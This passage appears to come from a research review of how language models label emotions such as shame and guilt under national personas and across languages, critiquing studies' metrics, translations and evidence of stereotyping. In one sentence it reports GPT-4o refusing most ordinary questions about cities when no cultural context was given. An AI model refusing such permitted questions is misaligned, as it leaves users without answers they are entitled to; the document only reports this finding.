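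A better test would compare full confusion matrices for different personas. The paper's main matrix pools GPT-4o's answers for all 15, which hides any differences between them. Its appendix has separate matrices for events from Austria, Malawi, China and Sweden, with the three most accurate and three least accurate personas for each country. Each row of these matrices covers only 50 events, so a change of five events moves a cell by ten percentage points. Choosing personas by accuracy also doesn't help much when their scores are this close: for Swedish events, the best personas scored 0.70 and the worst 0.68, a difference of about seven events in 350.

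Turdubaeva and Lee state that the models gave a higher proportion of shame answers for Chinese personas and classified guilt more accurately for individualist societies. This is their most direct evidence of a national stereotype, but they don't say how large either difference was. Their recall and precision figures combine all the personas, so readers can't calculate and compare the prediction ratios for shame with Chinese and American personas.

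### Recall by country

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also ran a forced-choice experiment with the same four models they had used for free answers. The "accuracy" they report for each country and emotion is actually recall. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of how models predict what people feel when they look at images, explains that if a researcher selects only the events of one emotion, the share of correct answers is by definition the recall for that emotion.

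These are some of the results, averaged over the four models.

| Country | Shame | Guilt | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| United States | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Sweden | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| China | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| India | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Honduras | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Malawi | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

In the Australian and American rows, the models recognized most of the guilt events but missed four out of five of the shame events. They might have tended to call Western shame guilt, which would fit the stereotype of Western guilt, but they might equally have called it sadness, as they did with many other emotions. The table of recalls doesn't distinguish these cases because it gives only the diagonal of the confusion matrix.

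The high figure for Malawi is just as ambiguous. The models may have been unusually good at identifying Malawian students' shame, or they may have answered "shame" for almost anything unpleasant that happened to a Malawian, which would raise recall for shame and lower precision. Only the other cells in the shame column could show which explanation is right.

Recall alone can also make a model seem accurate on a label it overuses. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found high recall for sadness in every country and conclude that models handle it fairly reliably. In the crossed experiment, GPT-4o also had high recall for sadness, at 89 per cent, but its precision was only 56 per cent. It found most of the sad events partly because it chose that label so often.

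The other countries don't follow the division between shame cultures and guilt cultures. Models recognized guilt about as well in Malawian events as in American ones, and about as well in Swedish events as in Indian ones. Recall for shame was lower for China than for Austria, Brazil or Bulgaria, which is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to answer "shame" for Chinese people, unless the Chinese events were too difficult. The models also differed on Chinese shame, with a recall of 0.57 for Gemma2-9B and only 0.17 for Mistral-7B.

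Kamruzzaman and colleagues seem to have tested each persona only on events from its own country, so their table mixes the effect of the persona with the effect of the events. Most of the variation probably comes from the events. Their study and the crossed experiment both used version 0.3 of Mistral-7B. In their study, its accuracy ranged from 0.48 for China to 0.77 for Malawi. In the crossed experiment, its accuracy was 0.46 for events from China and 0.75 for events from Malawi, and changing the persona moved its average by no more than two points.

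Mistral's recall for anger differed greatly between the two studies, however. It was 0.39 in the crossed experiment but averaged 0.69 across the 13 countries for which Kamruzzaman and colleagues give figures. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at about 0.63 and 0.65. The studies differed in their persona instructions, the exact question and the temperature setting, and one or more of these evidently changed how often the model recognized anger. A difference between two personas in a single experiment needs to be judged against variation of this size.

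### Problems with the published scores

Both papers also report F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so it should penalize a model that overuses a label. Neither paper's figures for countries or personas can penalize overuse properly. The reasons given here are inferences from the numbers, because the papers don't describe the calculations in enough detail.

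The F1 scores in Kamruzzaman and colleagues can be calculated from recall alone. If precision is always 1, F1 equals 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall). A recall of 0.65 for shame in Malawi then gives an F1 of 0.79, and a recall of 0.47 for guilt in China gives 0.64. Both match the published values, and the formula fits the rest of the table apart from small differences due to rounding and averaging.

The researchers probably calculated F1 separately for the events of each emotion. When every event is a shame event, any answer of "shame" is correct, so precision is always perfect. F1 then depends only on recall and doesn't measure how much the model overuses "shame" for other events.

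The persona table in Turdubaeva and Lee has a different problem. GPT-4o's F1 scores for the seven emotions average 0.74, but its F1 there is 0.22 to 0.31. Claude's falls to between 0.04 and 0.08, although its accuracy is around 0.69. Turdubaeva and Lee attribute the variation in F1 to biases in how models attribute emotions, but it more likely comes from answers that weren't on the list of options.

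All six models sometimes answered with words other than the seven emotions they were told to choose from. GPT-4o produced 22 such words, including embarrassment, regret and frustration. Common software for averaging F1 scores counts each one as an extra category with a score of zero, which lowers the average. GPT-4o's F1 scores for the seven allowed emotions add up to about 5.2. If it used 14 other words with some persona, its average over 21 categories would be about 0.25, which is in the published range.

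Few answers were off the list, though they included many different words. Every emotion had the same number of events, so a model's seven prediction ratios should add up to 7 if it always answers from the list. The totals run from about 6.7 for Claude to 6.9 for DeepSeek, which implies that 1 to 4 per cent of answers were off the list. A single "regret" among thousands of answers can lower F1 as much as a frequent error. The difference between GPT-4o's F1 of 0.31 for the Chinese persona and 0.22 for the New Zealand one may therefore reflect only how many off-list words appeared.

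Some personas also led models to answer in the local language. This could explain why Gemini's accuracy was lowest for the Spanish persona, at 0.68, and why its F1 there was only 0.08. If it sometimes wrote *tristeza* instead of *sadness*, the scoring would count a correct answer as a mistake.

Turdubaeva and Lee then tried structured output, a setting that makes a model's reply fit a fixed format. The invalid labels disappeared, and precision and recall rose for every model, but accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if a few invalid labels had caused the low averages. The collapse into sadness and the confusion of shame with guilt are therefore probably not side effects of badly formatted answers.

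In the experiment that combined nationality with gender, Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that specifying a male persona raised recall for anger and disgust, and specifying a female one raised it for fear and sadness. But for fear, recall for men is exactly 0.01 below the figure without gender in all 16 countries, and recall for women is exactly 0.05 above it. Separate measurements would normally vary more than that, so the gender table needs checking against the original answers before anyone relies on it. The figures for countries alone don't have this problem, and the ones for shame and guilt agree with the separate results for each model.

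### Forced-choice tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either nationality experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Several recent studies use fixed lists of emotions, but none uses national personas, and none has a list with both shame and guilt.

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) reports the most informative forced-choice experiment on the question of collapse. It tested seven models on 1,000 short scenes in which one event pleases one person and upsets another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote these without naming any emotion, starting from posts on a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. Two people then labelled the scenes. The models had to choose from five pleasant and five unpleasant emotions.

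GPT-5.5 did best. Unlike most of the 2024 models, it chose sadness too rarely, with a prediction ratio of 0.8. It overused embarrassment instead, with a ratio of 1.3. It also chose relief 2.3 times as often as the human labellers and missed four fifths of the joy scenes. Evidently a stronger model can still merge several emotions into one, but not necessarily into sadness. The comparison with ISEAR is loose, because embarrassment was the only option close to shame and the scenes weren't real experiences.

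The two labellers agreed on 88.5 per cent of the unpleasant emotions before discussing their differences. GPT-5.5 matched their final labels for about 77 per cent. Neither nationality study has such a human comparison, so it is unclear how many of the models' errors a careful human reader of ISEAR would also make.

*TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects models' quantitative reasoning, compares human and model confusion matrices. Human readers mislabelled 15 per cent of angry texts as disgust, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mislabelled 44 per cent. Both recognized at least 95 per cent of the sad texts. The human figure for anger is imprecise because it comes from only 20 texts, but the comparison suggests that the confusion between anger and disgust comes partly from the texts and partly from the model.

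*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) used nationality personas but collected ratings instead of forced choices. A later version covers GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models and 72 people in the United States read scenarios for 15 emotions and rated each scenario on 17 questions, such as how pleasant the situation was. The models' ratings separated the emotions more than people's did and varied less within each emotion. Nationality personas left this pattern essentially unchanged, which is consistent with the small effect of personas on accuracy in the crossed experiment. But the result concerns how distinct the emotions are, so a model could show the same pattern under every persona and still pick shame more often for one nationality.

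When the researchers removed the emotion's name from the prompt, the models identified the intended emotion only about half the time. Even recent models therefore don't reliably infer an emotion from a description when they have many to choose from.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) comes closer to testing cultural accuracy. It had six recent models play European Americans and Latin Americans, then compared their responses with those of people from both groups. All the models expressed emotions that connect people more than emotions that set them apart, and they differed from real people especially when playing European Americans. A shortage of training data about European Americans can't easily explain that result.

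The newest systems offer a better way to run a forced choice. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested several "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. It compared them with GPT-6 Luna and other systems on social-media posts in five languages, using only joy, sadness, anger and fear. Rewording the question changed the best systems' overall scores by only about one point. In an experiment with ISEAR's seven emotions and national personas, a decision model could return only the listed emotions, and its probabilities would show shifts too small to change the top answer.

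## Tests in other languages and evidence from the texts models learn from

The persona experiments described so far all used English prompts. An English prompt about a Japanese person may lead a model to repeat what English speakers have written about Japan, while a Japanese prompt may draw on what Japanese people write about themselves. Researchers have therefore asked models emotional questions in several languages. The answers often changed with the language, but they seldom came closer to those of its speakers. These tests help to narrow down why models associate Asian people with shame, for example, but they don't settle the question.

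### What the language of a prompt changes

A language model learns which words tend to go together in its training text. English text that mentions "a person from Japan" includes travel writing, news, psychology textbooks and popular books in the tradition of Benedict, much of it written by outsiders. A Japanese novelist describing a family quarrel has little reason to mention that the family is Japanese. A model could therefore learn a lot about how Japanese people describe their feelings without connecting any of it to the English word "Japanese".

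Prompting in a group's own language often fails to bring out what a model knows about the group. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The researchers then gave seven models questions with one American answer and one local answer. Naming the country in an English prompt usually produced the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often than asking in the local language without naming it. The questions concerned personal names, cities and customs, so the gap may differ in size for emotions.

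A language is also a rough stand-in for a country. Spanish text comes from Mexico, Spain and many other places, and a prompt in Spanish doesn't specify which one.

### Pride and shame in English and Japanese

The first study to test this for shame was small and used models that are now obsolete. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) began by measuring the distances between 271 emotion words in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words and phrases. If two languages organize emotions alike, the distances in one should correlate with those in the other.

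The average correlation between English and Japanese was 0.06 in models trained on one language each, but 0.49 in XLM-RoBERTa, a single model trained on many languages. The correlation with English also rose from 0.22 to 0.63 for Spanish and from 0.21 to 0.44 for Chinese. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that multilingual training had shifted the other languages' emotion words towards the English pattern. Some of the increase may instead have occurred because the single-language models came from different developers and learned from different kinds of text.

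Based on earlier psychology research, the researchers then tested for more pride in the United States and more shame in Japan. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, six situations, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers. For each situation, they measured the probability that the model assigned to the sentences "I feel proud", "I feel happy", "I feel ashamed" and "I feel embarrassed" in English and in Japanese. The pride words were not consistently more probable in English, nor were the shame words consistently more probable in Japanese.

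Havaldar and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 lacked knowledge of the two countries' norms, but their measure makes the result hard to interpret. They added up the log probabilities of all the word fragments in a sentence, and a sentence with more fragments tends to get a lower total. The model splits English and Japanese sentences differently. Comparing shame with pride within each language before comparing the languages would have removed much of this problem.

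In their last experiment, the researchers put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including how the models would feel if guests kept their shoes on in the house. For Japanese, the prompt was either in English and included "You live in Japan", or in Japanese and did not name the country. The other languages were tested the same way. Two volunteers for each language rated how closely the answers matched what they would expect from a native speaker. For Chinese and Japanese, the answers scored lower when the prompt was in that language than when it was in English and named the country.

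Only eight volunteers rated the answers, and a single rating covered both wording and cultural fit, so clumsy Japanese could have lowered a score as much as an emotion that didn't fit Japanese culture. Translation may also have caused some of the odd answers. When GPT-4 was asked in English to respond as someone living in Japan, its answer described being nervous about confronting a friend in the friend's home. Its answer in Japanese called this "a fun and exciting experience". But the Japanese prompt used the word *taiketsu*, which can also mean a match between rivals, so that answer may have been about a game.

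### A survey with known Japanese and American answers

*Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey* (Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) had a firmer standard of comparison, a 2010 study in which the psychologist Yuri Miyamoto and colleagues asked Americans and Japanese how they would feel in situations likely to cause mixed emotions. When they themselves succeeded, Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to combine happiness with a fear of troubling someone else.

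Dudy and colleagues used ChatGPT to write ten situations similar to those in an earlier survey of Japanese and American participants. They gave the new survey to five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70b, 80 times in each language, and checked the answers against seven differences between the two groups of participants. Four of the models each reproduced three of these differences and reversed another three, while GPT-3.5 reproduced four and reversed two. A model with no knowledge of either culture could easily have done as well. The original survey included shame and guilt, but neither is among the seven differences, so the result concerns emotional norms in general.

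The study is most useful because it varied the prompt's language and the participant's stated origin separately. Surveys in either English or Japanese could ask for ratings as an American or a Japanese participant. The researchers counted two sets of answers as similar on a measure if they found no significant difference between them.

In the English survey, changing the participant's stated nationality from American to Japanese left Mistral-7B's answers similar on all seven measures, Llama's on six, GPT-3.5's on four and Gemma's on three. It altered GPT-4's answers on every measure, which fits the nationality experiments on later models. When the language changed but the stated nationality did not, only Mistral gave similar answers on any measure. Language therefore influenced most of the models more than stated nationality did, although it did not reliably move their answers towards those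 of real Japanese people.

### Larger tests with native speakers

Newer studies use hundreds or thousands of questions instead of a handful. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) began with 400 questions of the form "How would you feel when...?", on subjects such as family, dress, food and religion. The researchers translated them from English into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish. At least five people from each of six countries then chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or no particular emotion, and the majority answer became the correct one for that country. This avoids a weakness of ISEAR, because people in every country judged the same events.

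The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt named the country.

| Country | English prompt | Local-language prompt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 48% (Arabic) |
| Germany | 51% | 50% (German) |
| Ethiopia | 54% | 29% (Amharic) |
| India | 40% | 40% (Hindi) |
| Mexico | 64% | 65% (Spanish) |

Asking GPT-4 questions in the local language barely improved its answers, and asking in Amharic made them much worse. Amharic text is scarce, so the model may have interpreted the questions less accurately.

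A program that always answered "no particular emotion" would outscore every model tested on Germany. The German annotators chose that answer for 87 per cent of the questions, while the best model scored 72 per cent. The program would also outscore GPT-4 on the United Arab Emirates, where annotators chose that answer for 58 per cent of the questions. Models seem to name an emotion too readily when a question asks about feelings. ISEAR can't reveal this tendency because its respondents had no neutral option.

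Naming the country made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy. In English, it raised accuracy by between zero and six percentage points. Belay and colleagues report a gain of 21 points in Hindi, but their own tables show accuracy of 41 per cent without the country and 40 per cent with it. The published examples suggest one reason. In six of the seven, GPT-4 gave the same answer for all six countries. It chose guilt for failing to tip a waiter, although the majority in Germany and the Emirates felt nothing in particular. It chose anger for having a marriage arranged by one's parents without being asked, although that was the majority answer only in the United States and the Emirates.

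This is the opposite of a national stereotype, because the model treated people in different countries as more alike than they were. The benchmark can't show whether the same happens with shame, because the annotators' instructions counted shame as a kind of guilt.

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in seven languages. Language models first found situations for which the predicted emotion varied between languages, and native speakers then labelled each situation with one of 14 emotions. The collection therefore leaves out most events about which everyone agrees, and scores are low. On the written situations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 62 per cent of the time in English, 48 per cent in Chinese and 30 per cent in Japanese.

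The list of emotions includes embarrassment but not shame or guilt. In Japanese, the models chose sadness and embarrassment much less often than native speakers did, a shortfall of roughly 20 per cent of all answers. No other language had a comparable gap. The figure combines the two emotions, so it doesn't show how much of the gap was embarrassment, but it gives no sign that models exaggerate shame when responding in Japanese. In English, by contrast, some models gave Asian personas extra shame and sadness.

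Dai and colleagues also varied the language of the instructions for two of the models. On Japanese situations with pictures, Gemma 3 27B scored 30 per cent with Japanese instructions, 39 per cent with Arabic and 44 per cent with English. They suggest that matching the languages may bring out stereotypes about the culture, but they did not test this, and Gemma may just follow Japanese instructions less well.

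Models also did worse in Spanish than in English in *Expressing Social Emotions*, the 2026 comparison of models with European Americans and Latin Americans. The human study had 598 participants, and the researchers summarized its results in nine findings. A model gained a point for each finding it reproduced and lost a point for each one it reversed. The six models scored between 1 and 4 when the prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas were in Spanish. Every model scored higher with English prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 2 to 6.

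The researchers infer that the models can access their knowledge of Latin Americans more easily in English. That is plausible, but this knowledge may consist largely of outsiders' generalizations. Much of the improvement came from matching the finding that Latin Americans express emotions more strongly overall. This is also a common belief in the United States, so a model could reproduce the finding from the stereotype alone.

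### Shame in Bollywood and Hollywood films

A model could learn such associations from a group's own texts. For *Social Norms in Cinema* (2025), Rai, Zaveri and colleagues collected the English subtitles of 2,738 Bollywood and 2,697 Hollywood films released after 1990. They searched the dialogue for "shame", "pride" and related words, and removed stock phrases such as "what a shame".

Researchers comparing Bollywood and Hollywood films found 5,409 shame dialogues in the Bollywood films and 1,221 in the Hollywood ones. Relative to the amount of dialogue, shame came up about four times as often in Bollywood, while pride was about equally common in both. A model that learned about India from the country's popular films could plausibly learn to associate it with shame.

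Characters also use the word differently in the two film industries. In Hollywood, shame tends to go with "I", sadness and the past, as when a character regrets a failure. In Bollywood it is more closely associated with "you", conflict and the present, because characters often use it to rebuke one another. In a persona experiment, researchers ask a model what someone would feel, but a line telling a disobedient son that he ought to be ashamed doesn't show that he is. The fourfold difference is therefore in how often characters talk about shame, and the difference in how often they feel it could be much smaller.

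GPT-4 extracted the reason for shame from each dialogue, and the researchers grouped the reasons by theme. Sexual behaviour, disrespect and departures from gender roles were more typical of Bollywood, while poverty, incompetence and causing harm were more typical of Hollywood. In both industries, characters shamed women mainly over sexuality and men over incompetence. An Indian annotator judged 11 per cent of a sample of Bollywood reasons to be wrong, compared with 2 per cent for an American annotator checking Hollywood reasons, so the themes are more reliable for Hollywood.

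Translation may also inflate the Bollywood count. The subtitles are English versions of mostly Hindi dialogue, and a translator may always write "shame" for *sharam*, even where the Hindi word means shyness or modesty. Rai and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the word by having GPT-4 look for unspoken shame in 100 scenes from each industry. It found 20 cases in Bollywood and five in Hollywood, but both human annotators agreed with it on only four of the Bollywood cases and one of the Hollywood cases. The annotators, like the ISEAR students, had trouble telling shame from guilt, and the researchers gave up the attempt.

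### Where the persona results may come from

The differences between personas have at least four possible causes: outsiders' descriptions of a group, textbook psychology, the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the wording of the persona prompt. More than one may contribute.

The evidence that models learned these associations from outsiders' descriptions is indirect. Models often do better when an English prompt names a group than when the prompt is in the group's own language, so much of what they have learned about other peoples seems to be tied to English. When models gave reasons for their answers, they also often attributed a Chinese person's feelings to Chinese culture but an American's to the event. Writers tend to use culture to explain the feelings of foreigners, but not of their compatriots. But many Indian newspapers and Bollywood subtitles are also in English, so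 a link between India and shame in English text could have come from Indians or from outsiders. Comparing models trained with and without particular kinds of text would distinguish between these sources.

The models' own words most directly suggest textbook psychology as the explanation, because the models wrote about harmony and family honour for some countries and individual rights for others. Turdubaeva and Lee also relate the extra shame they report for Chinese personas to research on collectivism, but they didn't test the connection. Models that consistently applied the textbook contrast between collectivist and individualist cultures should do well on surveys designed to measure it, but the models tested did not. The European Americans in *Expressing Social Emotions* expressed self-assertive emotions such as pride more strongly than emotions that connect people, as the textbooks predict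 for an individualist culture, while all six models reversed this pattern. Dudy and colleagues also found that models reversed published differences between Japan and the United States almost as often as they reproduced them. Textbook ideas may therefore shape how a model justifies an answer more than which emotion it picks.

The third candidate is instruction tuning, the training that turns a model into a chatbot. It could add stereotypes, suppress them, or just change the choice between similar words. The version of GPT-3 that Havaldar and colleagues tested had not been instruction-tuned and showed no consistent link between Japanese and shame. Several tuned models from 2024 did attribute more shame to Asian personas, but the comparison is weak because the models also differ in size and age, and the experiments had little in common.

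There is better evidence that tuning affects other parts of the behaviour. Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of their questions about cities when the prompt gave no cultural context, and they attribute the refusals to safeguards against bias. *Expressing Social Emotions* suggests that tuning for friendliness may explain why models attributed so many warm feelings to European Americans. Running the same persona experiment on one model before and after tuning would test the effect directly.

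The persona prompt may also create some of the differences, because the standard instructions invite answers that seem typical of a country. Milder wordings had less effect in several cases. "You live in Germany" barely changed GPT-4's answers in the benchmark by Belay and colleagues, and asking for ratings as a Japanese participant left several older models' answers mostly unchanged. Kamruzzaman and colleagues used the standard instructions and found regional differences in all four of their models. But these studies used different models and events, so the wording may not be why their results differ.

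*Expressing Social Emotions* comes closer to a controlled test, because the same models answered two kinds of question. When rating each persona separately, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Phi 4 rated European Americans as more expressive than Latin Americans. When asked directly which would be more expressive, Gemini chose the Latin American 86 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 82 per cent and Phi 54 per cent. The direct comparison evidently brought out an association that had not affected the separate ratings. Qwen 3 32B shifted in the opposite direction, rating Latin Americans as more expressive but choosing them in only 2 per cent of the direct comparisons.

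### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a model computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 represents emotions in similar ways across languages, datasets and writing styles. If so, the model probably doesn't have one concept of shame for Chinese and another for English. A persona would then work by making the shared concept more or less likely to come up. The study did not use national personas, so this point about personas is an inference from its results.

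To find where cultural context enters the model, Veselovsky and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on two versions of a question, one with more cultural context than the other, and copied the internal numbers from one run into the other, one layer at a time. The local answer became most likely when they copied from the middle layers, roughly the 23rd to the 30th. This held whether the context came from the language of the question or from a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", so the two kinds of prompt seem to act on the same part of the model.

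They then calculated the average difference between the model's internal numbers with and without such a sentence. Adding this difference to those numbers while the model answered, a technique called steering, partly reproduced the effect of naming the country. For Turkey, the model gave the local answer 56 per cent of the time with a Turkish prompt alone, 70 per cent with steering and 91 per cent when the prompt named the country.

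The researchers also had models write short stories. When the prompt named the country, the stories became more alike, and a language model used as a judge rated them as more stereotyped. Steered stories were nearly as varied as those written with no country named, and the judge rated them as less stereotyped than those from prompts that named it. This suggests that some of the stereotyping comes from naming the country, not from the model's knowledge of the culture. But steering also had a weaker effect on the factual questions, so the steered stories may be less stereotyped because steering moved the model less toward the culture.

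*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses a related method to distinguish knowledge a model has but doesn't use from knowledge it lacks. The method builds a profile of each country from features inside the model. Steering with these profiles improved the models' responses even when the prompt already described the culture, so an explicit prompt doesn't bring out everything a model has learned about a country.

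Neither steering study measured shame or guilt. Applying steering to the ISEAR events could help show whether a model attributes more shame because of the prompt's wording or because of what it has learned about a country. If the model attributed more shame when told to be "a person from China" but not when steered towards China, the instruction to play a role would be the more likely cause. If shame rose equally in both cases, the cause would more probably be what the model had learned about China.

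## Telling a stereotype from a real difference

A model that attributes more shame to Chinese people than to Americans may be repeating a stereotype or correctly describing a real difference. The persona experiments can't show which, because they don't measure how Chinese and American people would respond to the same events. Kamruzzaman and colleagues leave it to social science to determine how far nationality shapes emotions. But they also conclude that their models overgeneralize cultural norms, which depends partly on how large the real differences are.

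### Exaggeration and flattening

To compare a model with people, researchers need two numbers for each event, group and emotion. The first, *h*, is the share of people in the group who would choose that emotion for that event. The second, *m*, is the probability that the model chooses it when told to be a member of the group. For two groups, A and B:

difference between people = h(A) − h(B)

difference in the model = m(A) − m(B)

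The model exaggerates a real difference between groups if the difference it attributes to them has the same sign but is larger. If the signs are opposite, the model has the difference backwards.

Flattening means that a model's answers for a single group vary less than the members' own answers. A simple measure of variation is the chance that two randomly chosen answers name different emotions, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of each emotion's share of the answers.

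In this invented example, 100 people from each of two countries say what they would feel if a teacher criticized them in front of the class. A model then answers the same question 100 times for each country.

| | Shame | Anger | Sadness | Guilt | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People from A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| People from B | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| Model as a person from A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 34% |
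| Model as a person from B | 20 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 46% |

The model's answers correctly show that shame is more common in A, but they show a gap of 60 percentage points when the real gap is 10. They also make the people of each country too similar. Nationality explains about 1 per cent of the variation in who chose shame among the real people, compared with 36 per cent in the model's answers.

Exaggeration and flattening don't always occur together. A model that always answered "shame" for both countries would flatten each completely but show no difference between them. A model that answered "shame" 50% of the time for country A and 20% of the time for country B, with its other answers well spread out, would triple the real difference while flattening very little.

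Turdubaeva and Lee, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, set the temperature to zero, which can produce both errors by itself. At that setting, a model whose probabilities exactly matched the people in the table would answer shame every time for A and anger every time for B, turning the 10-point difference into 100 points. Totals over thousands of events are less extreme, because a small shift in probability changes the top answer only where two emotions are nearly tied.

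### What ISEAR cannot supply

Kamruzzaman and colleagues chose ISEAR because they knew of no other collection that links emotions to specific events and to people from many countries. ISEAR is a reasonable source of events, but it doesn't contain *h*, because each student started with an emotion and supplied an event.

ISEAR can therefore show how common exam failures are among stories of shame, but the test requires knowing how common shame is among people who fail exams. To calculate this from ISEAR, researchers would have to know how often people feel each emotion.

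Suppose exam failures make up 10 per cent of a country's shame stories and 5 per cent of its sadness stories, and that everyone who fails feels one or the other. If people there feel shame and sadness equally often, two thirds of those who fail feel shame (10 ÷ (10 + 5)). If they feel sadness four times as often as shame, only a third do (10 ÷ (10 + 4 × 5)). The survey would produce the same stories in both cases, although the most common reaction to failing is shame in the first case and sadness in the second.

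ISEAR doesn't show how often people of any country or religion feel each emotion, because every student was asked for one event per emotion. If a model labelled every event correctly, the share labelled as shame would therefore be about the same for Sweden and India.

The blank answers come closest to showing how often people feel an emotion. In several of the entries that Turdubaeva and Lee removed, students wrote that they had never felt guilt, shame or disgust. But they removed few entries, and many of those came from students who couldn't think of an example, so the entries can't support a comparison of 16 countries.

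The removed entries also show that some experiences don't fit a single label. A student who had to leave a sorority gave that event for shame, disgust and a third emotion, and the respondent who saw hardly any difference between shame and guilt gave no event for guilt. When a model answers "guilt" for an event a student reported under shame, the mismatch may have nothing to do with the student's country.

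Turdubaeva and Lee nevertheless interpret some mismatches as cultural. One Chinese student reported anger at South Korea winning more gold medals than China, while all the personas in their examples answered joy. They conclude that the models missed a concern with national status. That may be true of this student, but other Chinese readers, who were not asked, might have felt disappointed or not cared.

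Translation adds another problem. Liu and Giner-Sorolla (2023), in *Social-functional Characteristics of Chinese Terms Translated as "Shame" or "Guilt"*, identified eight common Chinese words that dictionaries translate as "shame" or "guilt". Five, including *xiu chi* and *diu lian* (losing face), usually become "shame", and three, including *nei jiu*, usually become "guilt". The researchers asked 40 Chinese speakers about experiences that went with each word and used the answers to write eight scenarios. Then 85 other Chinese speakers and 83 English speakers chose emotion words for the scenarios.

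The eight Chinese words fell into a shame-like group and a guilt-like group, but only some closely matched their English translations. Earlier research on Mandarin had found three groups, so even the number of groups depends on which words and questions researchers use. Liu and Giner-Sorolla point out that many studies use *xiu chi* for shame and *nei jiu* for guilt, while others don't report their Chinese words. A questionnaire using *diu lian* would probably collect different events from one using *xiu chi*, which could change a model's accuracy on "Chinese shame".

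People can have a feeling that their language has no word for. Liu and Giner-Sorolla describe a study from 2000 in which Americans could tell apart scenarios for five kinds of Chinese shame, though English has no separate words for the five kinds.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

No published study seems to have run the full test for shame and guilt. Belay and colleagues asked people in six countries about the same situations, but they scored models against each country's majority answer. That discards the share of people who gave each answer, which the test requires. Researchers have come closer to the full test in studies of opinions and values.

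In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama 3) the profiles of real survey respondents and had the models answer in their place. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in answers a respondent's group explained, both for the real respondents and for the models. Americans' political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in their own answers about gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 per cent for people and up to 67 per cent for the models.

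The models also exaggerated differences on the World Values Survey, which had respondents from 63 countries. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, it overstated the importance of group membership in 31 of 32 comparisons. It still did so in 26 of 28 when it gave a probability for every option, so having to choose one answer doesn't fully explain the exaggeration. The stronger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

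In up to 41 per cent of the comparisons on values, a model showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points between groups that differed by at most 10 points in the human data. The models were also poor guides to what is typical of a group. Their single answers predicted individuals' values correctly 17 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a simple table of the most common answers among similar people.

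The smaller effects in this study are less certain than the large ones. The models answered for only about 100 respondents per question, and the measure of explained variation comes out too high in small samples. If 100 people in five equal groups gave answers unrelated to their group, the groups would still appear to explain about 4 per cent of the variation on average. An error of that size can't explain a gap of 50 points or more. But the typical excess was only about 3 to 14 points, and the error grows with the number of groups, so it could matter a good deal when researchers compare many countries.

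In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Mahammed Kamruzzaman and Gene Louis Kim compared national personas directly with people. They asked four models questions from Pew Research Center and Gallup surveys about whether people view a country favourably, repeating them 100 times for each case. The table shows some of the averages.

| Who judges which country | People with a favourable view | Favourable answers from the models |
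|---|---|---|
| Poles on the United States | 93% | 100% |
| Canadians on the United States | 57% | 99.9% |
| Hungarians on the United States | 44% | 99.6% |
| Americans on Canada | 88% | 100% |
| Americans on Mexico | 59% | 100% |
| Americans on Iran | 15% | 0.2% |

The models almost erased the 49-point difference between Poles and Hungarians, but widened the 44-point difference between Americans' views of Mexico and Iran to nearly 100 points. In every row, they also gave nearly the same answer each time, although real Canadians, Hungarians and Americans often disagree among themselves.

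The models matched people's rankings more closely than their percentages. The rank correlation was 0.83 for Americans' views of ten countries and 0.68 for ten nationalities' views of the United States, although the second figure was close to zero for GPT-4o alone. When the models had to match countries with good and bad attributes, the Canadian persona's answers about the United States were favourable only 32 per cent of the time. The same persona can therefore be far more or far less favourable than real Canadians, depending on the type of question.

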